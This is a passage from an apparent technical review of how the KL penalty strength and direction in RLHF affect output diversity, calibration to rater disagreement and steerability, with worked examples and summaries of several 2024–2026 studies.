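The argument for saying "probably" applies only when there is a fact to be uncertain about. Requests for a random number, a joke, a story or one of two synonyms have no best answer. A model can express uncertainty about a fact by including "probably" in a single reply, but adding the word to a number does not make the number random.

Christiano acknowledged this limitation and traced it to the reward. A reward model scores one response to one prompt, so its score cannot reflect how people's preferences depend on what else the policy might have written. For example, the number 97 is a good reply to one user but a poor one if every user gets it, and a rater who sees only one reply has no reason to mark it down. Christiano thought training could still reach a sensible random strategy in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

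With a small β, a tiny difference in score between jokes can make the policy tell one of them almost every time. Users would notice hearing the same joke every day, though they might barely notice the difference in quality.

The same limitation affects how developers choose the strength of the KL penalty. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI had compared several KL limits for WebGPT, a question-answering model, by having people rate the factual quality of its answers. Raters shown three story ideas from each model side by side would probably have favoured a setting that kept the policy closer to its starting point. InstructGPT's best β of 0.01 to 0.02 also came from ratings of responses, so it is better evidence about what produces good single answers than about what produces good sets of answers.

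gwern suggested giving the reward model and the policy each rater's identification number. If 100 raters had each rolled a die before choosing a number, a model asked to answer as "rater 101" would have no number to remember and would have to produce a new one. Each further invented rater would give another draw. This keeps each response sharp for a given rater and puts the variety in the choice of rater, much as the roles in *Forty Shades of Blue* later did.

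Christiano listed other uses for a varied policy, such as offering a user several drafts or taking a majority vote among chains of reasoning. He thought OpenAI should offer both the instruction-trained model and the purely generative one. A narrow range of default outputs would matter less if users could always ask for something different, but preference training can also make a model harder to steer.

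### Disagreement as noise

Another defence of sharp policies is that much of the disagreement among raters is error. *Diverse Preference Learning* raised this possibility about the 37% of comparisons on which its raters disagreed.

If all that disagreement were random error, and every comparison were equally hard, each rater would choose the better response about 75% of the time. A policy that matched the raters exactly would then give the worse response about a quarter of the time. A majority vote of three independent raters would be right more often, about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 97%. A small β has a similar effect because it amplifies the majority's choice.

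For a factual question or a broken computer program, this is what a developer should want. But the same labels could come from a population in which a quarter of people hold a different view and label without error. The policy would then suppress the answers they prefer just as thoroughly. The Bradley-Terry model gives both cases the same reward gap, so no choice of β can make the policy commit to one answer in the first case and keep the minority view in the second.

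Asking raters to judge the same pair twice could help to separate random error from stable disagreement. Suppose 80% of choices favour one response. If the other 20% are random slips by people who all agree, a rater will give different answers 32% of the time. If the population consists of two stable groups, each rater will give the same answer both times. This comparison is impossible in a dataset with one label per pair.

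Even repeated questions would not settle every case. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that people's preferences change with time and context, so a rater who changes answers has not necessarily made a mistake. The lecture treats combining conflicting preferences as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. People who combine preferences must decide whose count, which would be unnecessary if every dissenting label were an error.

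Voting also removes only errors that raters make independently. If most raters choose a worse answer because it is longer, sharpening amplifies their mistake. Sharpening removes random errors on clear questions, but on close ones it can exaggerate a majority that arose by chance. When 100 people rate a pair on which the population is evenly divided, chance alone will often produce a split of 55 to 45, which a β of 0.1 turns into 88 to 12.

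### Counting only the good responses

Some of the variety that training removes was never useful. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured effective semantic diversity, the variety that remains when bad responses earn no credit. In its simplest form, this is the number of different valid responses divided by the number of samples.

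Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first model's output includes 16 programs that run, and these do 12 different things. The second model's includes 28 that run, and these do 17 different things. The second model repeats itself more among its working programs, but its effective diversity, measured over all 32 programs, is higher, at 53% against 38%.

The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks by taking competition problems and removing the goal. Each prompt described the input and the form of the function but not what to compute. They sampled 32 programs per task and ran them on a fixed set of inputs. A program was valid if it ran without error and always returned something, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every input. They also collected responses to 100 story prompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge their quality and similarity.

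They compared models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, including the Tulu versions, at different stages of training. The table shows how the later stages differed from SFT, in standard deviations. Differences above 0.8 are conventionally considered large.

| Change relative to SFT | Programs: DPO | Programs: RL | Stories: DPO | Stories: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.51 | +3.19 | +1.52 | +5.79 |
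| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.52 | −2.29 | −1.61 | −4.67 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 | +2.49 | +0.96 | +2.76 |

In every column, variety fell when measured without regard to quality, but effective diversity, which accounts for quality, rose. The gains for DPO on programs could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Base models had the lowest effective diversity because so many of their responses failed.

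Among working programs alone, however, the reinforcement learning models had about 3.1 standard deviations less semantic variety than the SFT models. Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference training produces more duplicates among good programs, but also enough additional good programs to outweigh them. Training can therefore remove errors and reduce variety among the remaining outputs at the same time, as happened in Olmo 3.

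Which effect matters depends on how much trouble failed programs cause. Someone who can read only five programs benefits from a model whose programs usually run. A researcher who can generate thousands and automatically discard the broken ones may do better with the SFT model, whose working programs repeat each other less.

The scoring also favours quality more than its name suggests. For each pair of stories, the researchers multiplied the two quality scores together, then multiplied the result by a measure of how different the stories were. If average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the difference measure falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.32, although the stories have become much more alike. A judge that favours the trained models' style would also raise the score in this way.

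The formula for programs has a different flaw, which is that it counts a working program and a broken one as a varied pair. If all the working programs do the same thing, the score is 0.39 when 8 of 32 programs run and 0.52 when 16 run. The simpler count of distinct working programs would be one in both cases. The study is good evidence that measuring raw variety overstates what users lose from training, but weaker evidence that training made the models' good ideas more varied.

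### Several views in one response

On contested questions, a single response can contain the variety of answers that a base model spreads over many responses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Under Overton pluralism, it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, possibly in one response. Under steerable pluralism, it can adopt a particular perspective on request.

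A model can lose variety across its responses while gaining variety within each one. If a base model argues "yes" in half its responses and "no" in the other half, the entropy of its position is 0.69 nats. A model that always explains both sides has an entropy of zero, but a person who asks only once learns more from it.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found this pattern in Llama 2. The researchers took yes-or-no questions from the ConflictingQA dataset, drew five responses to each from the base and chat models, and had GPT-4 classify them as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses gave one side. The chat model mostly gave both sides, and its five responses were more alike, so Overton pluralism had risen while distributional pluralism had fallen.

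According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers see Overton pluralism as compatible with ordinary alignment because long conversational answers usually include a few perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests, however, that RLHF may encourage it only to the extent that users prefer such answers. Developers can also train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier method combined the outputs of several community-specific models.

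Adding perspectives does not always improve an answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring both coverage, the share of people's actual views that a response includes, and validity, the share of the response's views that people actually hold. If people hold four views on a question and a response lists three of them along with three that nobody holds, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. Text-davinci-002's reply about bugs was written as a balanced answer, although the question had no opposing views to weigh.

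Both measures require someone to decide which views belong in the reference set, and that set may differ between groups. If a view is wrongly left out, users of a sharp policy cannot find it by asking again. When a base model expresses a minority's view in 10% of its responses, a person who asks ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. That chance falls to zero if an aligned model always gives the same balanced summary and the summary omits the view.

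## Whether changing β or the sampling temperature brings variety back

One of the few direct tests of whether a larger β restores variety found that it reduced variety instead. This is surprising if a small β is what makes a model narrow. Retraining with a larger β should then make the model more varied, because the target distribution moves back towards the reference policy, which is usually more varied.

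### A sweep with the opposite result

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 posts with summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 comparisons, and then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the main runs, with β at 0.05, RLHF made the summaries of each post much more alike than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had. They repeated the training with β at 0.01, 0.5 and 1, and found that larger values gave summaries that were less varied and generally worse.

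The target distribution does not predict this. If one summary scores a point higher than another, the target multiplies its reference odds by about 485 million at β = 0.05, but only by 2.7 at β = 1. A policy that matched the target at β = 1 should write summaries almost as varied as the SFT model's. The trained policy was probably far from its target, which suggests that the explanation lies in how training proceeded.

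In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 summaries of a post and the reward model picks one. Measured by n-grams and embeddings across different posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries or more so, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied, so selecting by reward did not by itself produce a uniform style.

Kirk and colleagues do not explain the sweep's result, but noise is one possible explanation among several. PPO estimates how much better each token did than expected, and the researchers rescaled these estimates to a standard size. Under a strong penalty, the policy soon reaches a point where moving further would increase the penalty about as much as the reward. The remaining estimates would then be mostly error, and rescaling would produce full-sized updates from them. Random updates can narrow a policy even when they favour no particular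 answer.

Training might also optimize the entropy part of the penalty less accurately than the cross-entropy part, in which case a larger β would push the policy towards the SFT model's most likely summary. Length is another possible explanation, since larger values of β gave shorter answers in Park and colleagues' DPO experiments, and short summaries of the same post have less room to differ.

Measuring each policy's divergence from the SFT model would help test these ideas. A policy very close to the SFT model would produce responses of about the same variety and length. If the run at β = 1 ended far from the SFT model, the penalty had failed to keep the policy close.

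Kirk and colleagues' sweep covers one task and one model. On general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. β also had little of the expected effect in GX-Chen and colleagues' sweep, where most runs settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers across a thirtyfold range of β.

### A penalty that preserves variety

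A stronger penalty did preserve variety in a simpler experiment. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points joined by one-way links. The prompt names a start and a destination, and the model writes a path one point at a time. The reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model with SFT on ten random paths for each of about a fifth of the connected pairs.

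Without a KL penalty, the basic policy-gradient algorithm reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but variety kept falling. By the end, the model wrote only one path for each pair, even in 100 attempts.

Wang and colleagues prove that variety tends to fall in this way even when no wrong steps remain. Suppose two next steps both lead to the destination and each has a probability of 50%. Sampling either step raises its logit and lowers the other's, so the policy might move to 52–48 or 48–52. The average change in the log-odds is zero, but both results are less even than the original split. The probabilities continue to drift at random, and once one step is nearly certain, the policy rarely samples the other, so the other's probability rarely recovers. GRPO would avoid this particular drift, because it subtracts the average reward and so makes no reward-driven update when every sampled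 answer is correct.

With a KL penalty, training can settle only where each step *k* either has zero probability or satisfies

$$\pi(k) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\, e^{v(k)/\beta}$$

where *v*(*k*) is the chance that a path containing that step is valid. This is the target distribution again, applied to one step at a time. The zero-probability case means that the penalty does not guarantee the return of a step that training has already eliminated.

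The formula also shows why the starting model has to be capable: a strong penalty preserves whatever the reference policy does, including its mistakes. Suppose only one next step leads to the destination, and the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.1%. The trained policy takes that step 96% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 0.27% of the time at β = 1.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a larger β gave more distinct correct paths but lower accuracy on the training pairs. When they added pairs absent from SFT, a β of 0.0001 gave the best balance. Stronger KL penalties kept the model from learning the new pairs, while removing the penalty made it forget old ones. Another algorithm, Q-learning, preserved variety without a KL penalty when rewarded for each step, because it learns the same value for every valid next step.

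These conditions were much more favourable to the penalty than those of the summarisation study. The reward was exact, the network was tiny and the SFT data showed several correct answers to each prompt. Any of these differences might explain why the two studies disagree.

### Defaults and instructions

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training also weakens a model's ability to follow such requests. The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested both copies on questions not used in that training.

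Their β is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, so their range of 5 to 1,000 corresponds to coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.001. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 after RLHF, with their β values converted to KL coefficients.

| KL coefficient | Questions on which the model chose the trained side by default | Probability left on the two answer letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% |
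| 0.05 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% |

Because the results average over training in both directions, an untrained model would score 50%. The trained side gains most of its dominance as the coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.02, which fits the size of the rewards. When all the preference labels favoured one side, the typical reward gap between the two answers was 0.08 to 0.5. A gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by 4.5 at a coefficient of 0.2, and by about 3 million at 0.02.

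The last column is a reason for caution. The researchers trained the models to answer in full sentences but tested them on the letters A and B. The untrained model put more than 90% of its probability on those letters, while the trained models put most of theirs on other tokens. However, written answers showed the same trend. On a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, the average default score rose from 4.4 at a coefficient of 0.2 to 6.2 at 0.001.

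Dierking and colleagues tested steerability by telling each model to answer according to one side of a value, then the other. A multiple-choice question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Steerability fell during RLHF at every KL coefficient, and it fell faster at smaller ones.

In written answers, by contrast, the stronger KL penalty left the model harder to steer. Before training, the answers scored an average of 6.3 out of 7 for following the requested side. After RLHF, they scored 4.3 with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and 5.4 with 0.001. The drop in scores depended on how long training lasted, not on how weak the penalty was.

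The DPO experiments give clearer evidence that β has an effect, though only in multiple choice. GPT-4.1 mini remained steerable on more than 80% of questions with β at 2, but on fewer than 25% with β at 0.05. The trained side became the default at every β, as expected from the DPO loss when every label favours the same side. Each setting had only one run per β value and side, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

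A model might fail to follow an instruction because it will not give the requested answer, or because it can no longer tell which answer fits. To tell these causes apart, Dierking and colleagues described one side of a value and asked the model which of two answers matched it. After SFT towards one side, the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 recognized the matching answer fell from 76% to 11%, and its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. Most steering failures came with a recognition failure, and a smaller group looked like refusals.

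The researchers then trained the narrowed models on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. A model can therefore keep a strong default and still follow instructions to override it. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, though, so some of the recovery may be transfer between nearly identical tasks.

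The multiple-choice figures also overstate how much SFT had removed. When the narrowed models had to argue for the opposite side in their own words, their answers still leaned toward that side, averaging 5.1 out of 7, compared with 6.3 before training.

**Disagreement among raters.** In another set of runs, the majority's side won 75% of the training questions. At a coefficient of 0.001, that side became the default on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. Each question had only one label, so the reward model learned the general pattern and scored the majority's side higher on almost every question. With a 55–45 split, the reward gaps were much smaller, and the majority's side became the default on 70% of questions.

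### Choosing the mix of views directly

Dierking and colleagues also propose an objective that lets a developer choose how often each view should appear. It adds a second penalty to the usual one:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here *p* is the share of the policy's responses that express each view, *q* is the mix the developer wants, and κ is the weight on matching it. In the exact solution, the relative probabilities of responses that express the same view stay as they would be under ordinary RLHF. Only the shares of the views change:

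$$p(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

Suppose all responses with the same view earn the same reward. In the 80–20 example with β = 0.1, the odds of the majority's view under ordinary RLHF are about a million to one. With κ = 1 and an even mix as the goal, the odds fall to 3.5 to 1. They approach 4 to 1, the raters' split, as β approaches zero. A developer could therefore use a small β to improve the quality of responses within each view without eliminating either view.

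The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to place each response on a seven-point scale between the two sides. In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded one cultural value and set a target mix for another. In one run, the share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other, the share rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

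Those figures pool answers across many questions, because estimating a separate mix for each question would take too many samples. A model could therefore match the target while answering every question one-sidedly, as long as it favoured different sides on different questions. Someone who asked the same question repeatedly might see no variety. The researchers have not yet shown that the method preserves steerability.

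### Errors in the reward model

A very small β raises reward on the training prompts, but it can also cause reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stops improving or falls. In the route-finding example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 let the policy find the one valid step. By the same arithmetic, if a response has a reference probability of 0.1% and a reward score one point too high, a policy with β at 0.1 produces it 96% of the time, even though people would not consider it better than the alternatives.

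Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, with PPO at several values of β, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller reward model, average performance on 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β shrank. Performance held up better at low β with the larger one, so they used a β of 0.0325 with it instead of 0.05. They attribute the difference to larger reward models being harder to exploit.

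Reward scale could also contribute. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise rewards, and they note that reward models can have very different score ranges. If the larger model's scores were closer together, the same β would have acted as a stronger penalty. But they report that PPO was robust to such differences in their experiments.

Over-optimisation shows up on only some tests. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were highest at the lowest β, while scores on grade-school mathematics fell. GPT-4 supplied the preferences behind the reward models and also judged AlpacaEval 2, so optimising harder for the reward model raised win rates there. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen a β that damaged other abilities.

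The researchers did not measure variety. Better reward models may let developers use a smaller β without losing quality, but a smaller β still sharpens the target distribution. Progress in preventing over-optimisation could therefore reduce variety further.

### Sampling temperature after training

Raising the sampling temperature requires no further training, so it is the easiest repair to try. Applied to the probabilities of whole responses, a temperature *t* turns the target distribution into

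$$\pi^*(y)^{1/t} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/t}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta t)}$$

The reward's divisor is now β*t*, as if the developer had trained with a larger β. But the temperature also flattens the reference policy, which is where most of the model's knowledge of sensible text comes from. In the example with three ways of finishing "The sky this morning is", this makes a visible difference:

| | blue | grey | green |
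|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Trained with β = 0.1, sampled at *t* = 10 | 40.9% | 46.6% | 12.6% |
| Trained with β = 1 | 59.8% | 36.5% | 3.7% |

No temperature can make "blue" the most probable word again, because temperature never changes the order of the probabilities. A high temperature also makes "green", the worst answer, more common than it was before training. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the result would be nonsense, because at *t* = 10 a token that had been a thousand times less likely than the best one becomes half as likely as the best one.

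Ordinary sampling applies the temperature to one token at a time, which can give a different result from applying it to whole replies. Suppose a model begins a reply with "Yes" or "Well", each with a probability of 50%. "Yes" ends the reply, while "Well" leads to one of 100 equally likely continuations. At *t* = 2, token-level sampling still begins half of its replies with "Well". Applying the same temperature to whole replies means taking the square root of each reply's probability, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This raises the probability of "Well" to 91%, because its original 50% was spread over 100 replies.

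Soft Preference Learning, which trains a model towards a sequence-level scaling, did better than raising the sampling temperature. But sequence-level scaling is not automatically safe, because an opening word such as "Well" would gain as much probability from leading to 100 nonsensical responses as from leading to 100 sensible ones. Soft Preference Learning may have succeeded partly because training stopped before the policy reached the scaled distribution.

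*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, by Verine and colleagues, argues that lowering the sampling temperature can improve quality, but raising it often fails to cover more of the good answers. For temperature to work in both directions, training must already have rewarded coverage, and preference training usually rewards concentrating on fewer answers instead.

### Selective sampling

High temperatures do the most harm at tokens that determine the answer. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a word problem about sports equipment, where the model has to state the price of a pair of cleats. Its most probable token, "20", leads to the correct total of 115, while "30" leads to 105. Many other words in the solution could change without affecting the answer.

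They define the sampling risk at each position as the average accuracy the model loses by sampling the next token instead of choosing the most probable one, if it chooses the most probable token at every later position. If always choosing the most probable token gives the correct answer and 30% of sampled tokens would lead to a wrong one, the risk is 0.3.

Entropy alone cannot identify these positions reliably, because it can be high either when several tokens would be good or when the model cannot predict which one is right. The method therefore uses a small classifier trained to predict risk from the model's internal representations. At risky positions, the method takes the most probable token. Elsewhere, it samples at a high temperature, using min-p sampling to exclude tokens much less likely than the most probable one.

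They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems, drawing 25 answers to each problem. The table gives the area under the curve of variety against accuracy as the temperature changes, and a larger area is better.

| | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Min-p sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

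The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew at higher temperatures. About 500 training problems were enough for the classifier, and a classifier trained on prealgebra also helped with GSM-Symbolic.

Troshin and colleagues measured variety mainly by distinct n-grams among correct answers, so some of the gain may be different wording of the same solution. They did not compare the model with its base version, so it is unclear how much of the variety lost in training their method recovers. Labelling the risky positions requires answers that a program can check. A story has few risky positions, and its quality may depend on many small choices together. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers in one prompt, is easier to apply to stories.

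### Decoding-time realignment

Decoding-time realignment changes the effective β after training by combining the trained policy with its reference policy. It relies on the fact that the exact solutions for different coefficients lie along a single curve. If π\* is the solution for β, the solution for β/*w* is

$$\pi_{\beta/w}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-w}\; \pi^*(y)^{w}$$

The combined policy equals the reference policy at *w* = 0 and the trained policy at *w* = 1, and it is sharper than the trained policy when *w* is above 1. In the sky example, combining the reference with the β = 0.1 policy at *w* = 0.1 gives 59.8% for "blue", 36.5% for "grey" and 3.7% for "green". A policy trained with β = 1 has exactly these probabilities, and no sampling temperature applied to the β = 0.1 policy could reproduce them.

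For longer responses, software cannot rescale the probability of every possible text, so it mixes the two models' logits at each token, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. This is an approximation, for the same reason that token-level temperature differs from sequence-level temperature. Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO uses the same kind of mixture during training to estimate the effect of a slightly different β.

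A developer could use the method to try many values of β after a single training run, or choose a different *w* for stories than for mathematics. Both models must process every token, which roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size. Lowering *w* also loses some of the reward gained in training.

The method can partly repair narrowing that arose during training. Suppose two equally good answers had probabilities of 60% and 40% under the reference policy, but training left them at 99% and 1%. Mixing the two policies at *w* = 0.5 gives 92% and 8%, whereas the exact solution for any β would have kept the 60–40 split.

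Mixing the final model with its reference policy cannot recover variety that the reference policy never had. In the Think version of Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety came from SFT, so mixing the final model with its SFT checkpoint would not reverse most of that loss.

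## Whether the direction of the KL penalty matters

β sets the strength of the KL penalty, but the penalty also depends on the order of the two distributions it compares. Some researchers argue that the usual order makes policies settle on one kind of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that β and the scale of the rewards matter more than the order.

### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL from a policy to another distribution averages over the policy's responses, so it is high when the policy produces responses that are improbable under the other distribution. Forward KL averages over the other distribution's responses, so it is high when the policy gives low probability to responses that are common under that distribution. The standard RLHF penalty is the reverse KL from the policy to the reference policy.

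Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centered at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three models of it.

| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow bell curve on one peak | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| A wide bell curve across both peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Both peaks exactly | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target distribution has two separate peaks and the model has to be a single bell curve. Minimising reverse KL gives a narrow curve that covers one peak and misses the other, while minimising forward KL gives a wide curve that covers both but also puts probability in the empty middle. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering.

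GX-Chen and colleagues base their reply on the last row. A model flexible enough to reproduce both peaks can reach zero divergence in either direction, so both directions have the same optimum. In their simulations, fitting a bell curve produced the textbook contrast, but a policy with a separate probability for each outcome covered both peaks with either direction.

### The penalty and the distance to the target

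Training involves two divergences that are easy to confuse. The first is the penalty, which measures how far the policy is from the reference policy. The second is the reverse KL from the policy to the target distribution, which is minimised by maximising the objective with the standard penalty.

Reversing the KL penalty changes the target, but it does not make training minimise forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the new objective is not the gradient of forward KL towards any fixed target. A developer who wanted to minimise forward KL towards a chosen target would run SFT on samples from that target. Methods that sample answers, keep the good ones and fine-tune on them approximate this.

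### The optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the best policy is no longer exponential in the reward. Setting the objective's derivative to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$r(y) + \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \Lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The table applies the formula to the 80–20 example, with equal reference probabilities.

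| β | Minority answer, reverse-KL penalty | Minority answer, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | practically 0% | 0.4% |

Under the forward-KL penalty, the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β when β is small. The direction of the penalty therefore matters a great deal at a fixed β, but a developer could also get a minority share of 3.5% from a reverse-KL penalty by raising β to 0.42.

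With more than two responses, the two penalties give different policies even at the same average reward. In the sky example, a forward-KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives "grey" a probability of 74%, "blue" 25% and "green", the worst answer, 0.8%. A reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.13 gives the same average reward, but with "grey" at 70%, "blue" at 30% and "green" at 0.002%. The forward-KL policy gives the worst answer more probability and divides the rest less evenly between the two good answers.

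A forward-KL penalty also keeps equally rewarded answers in their reference proportions, so reversing the penalty's direction in RLVR cannot make the target's correct answers more varied. When the task was to choose between 1 and 2, ordinary training kept less variety than MARA under both penalties.

### DPH-RL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, identify reverse KL as a primary cause of diversity collapse in RLVR. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training problem from the starting model. If at least six are correct for Llama, or seven for Qwen, it trains on that problem using only a penalty for diverging from the starting model. It trains on all other problems using the reward, with no KL penalty.

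The researchers tried several f-divergences, a family with the general form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)$$

where *f* is convex and *f*(1) = 0. Choosing *f*(*u*) = *u* log *u* gives the KL divergence from *P* to *Q*, and −log *u* gives it in the other direction. Jensen-Shannon divergence, another member, averages the KL divergences of *P* and *Q* from their midpoint. The forward-KL version of DPH-RL amounts to SFT on correct answers that the starting model wrote.

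Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to write database queries for the Bird benchmark. The table also shows results on Spider, a different set of queries, and on mathematics, neither of which was part of the training. Pass@1 here is measured on the single answer produced by choosing the most probable token at each step.

| | Bird: pass@1 | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: pass@1 | Spider: pass@16 | Mathematics: average pass@*k* |
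|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL perform almost equally well on Bird. Forward KL does much better on the other tasks, so its advantage mainly reflects less forgetting. In a separate run on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@*k* was 70.4% with forward KL, 68.0% with reverse KL and 65.4% before training.

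These comparisons vary more than the penalty's direction, since DPH-RL also changes which problems the penalty applies to and gives the model correct answers to imitate. The penalty's strength also had a large effect. Raising the weight on the Jensen-Shannon term from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%. Applying that term to every training problem raised pass@16 further, to 76.6%, above the starting model's score, but pass@1 fell to 57.4%.

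### Binary rewards

Dymetman (2026) makes a different argument against reverse KL in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The "filtered model" is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. The reverse KL from a language model to the filtered model is infinite, because the language model always assigns wrong answers some probability.

That alone need not be a problem, since the ordinary target is very close to the filtered model when β is small. For example, if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the target at β = 0.1 is right 99.96% of the time.

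The more serious problem arises when a model cannot represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with a policy that generates three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward if the first and last match. The policy chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third cannot depend directly on the first. It gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% to 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six other correct sequences.

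Minimising forward KL to the filtered model kept more variety but raised the policy's accuracy only from 35% to 39%. When a model is too limited to separate right from wrong answers, forward KL preserves both.

Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training at small β still led to collapse, even with exact gradients. Starting from a policy trained at a larger β substantially reduced the collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues' point about flexible models therefore holds for the optimum, but training may not reach that optimum.

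### DMPO

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL and propose distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO). For each group of sampled responses, DMPO sets target shares proportional to *e*<sup>*r*/α</sup>, where α is a temperature. It then adds a loss to GRPO that moves the policy's relative preferences within the group toward those shares.

The researchers tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each solution against one from a conventional solver, with invalid solutions scoring zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. In a separate test, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

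These results are weak evidence about KL direction. Forward KL inspired the method, but for stability the researchers chose a loss that is the squared difference between the two sets of shares. The scores also measure the quality of solutions, not their variety. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's.

DMPO also computes the policy's shares from average log-probability per token. Suppose two 400-token responses have rewards of 1 and 0, with α = 1. The target shares are 73% and 27%, and matching them requires a gap of one nat per token, or 400 nats for the whole response. If two responses have equal length and reward, the loss pushes their probabilities towards equality, even if the reference policy gives one a much higher probability. DMPO's gains may therefore come from a different target rather than from the direction of the divergence.

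### Two direct comparisons

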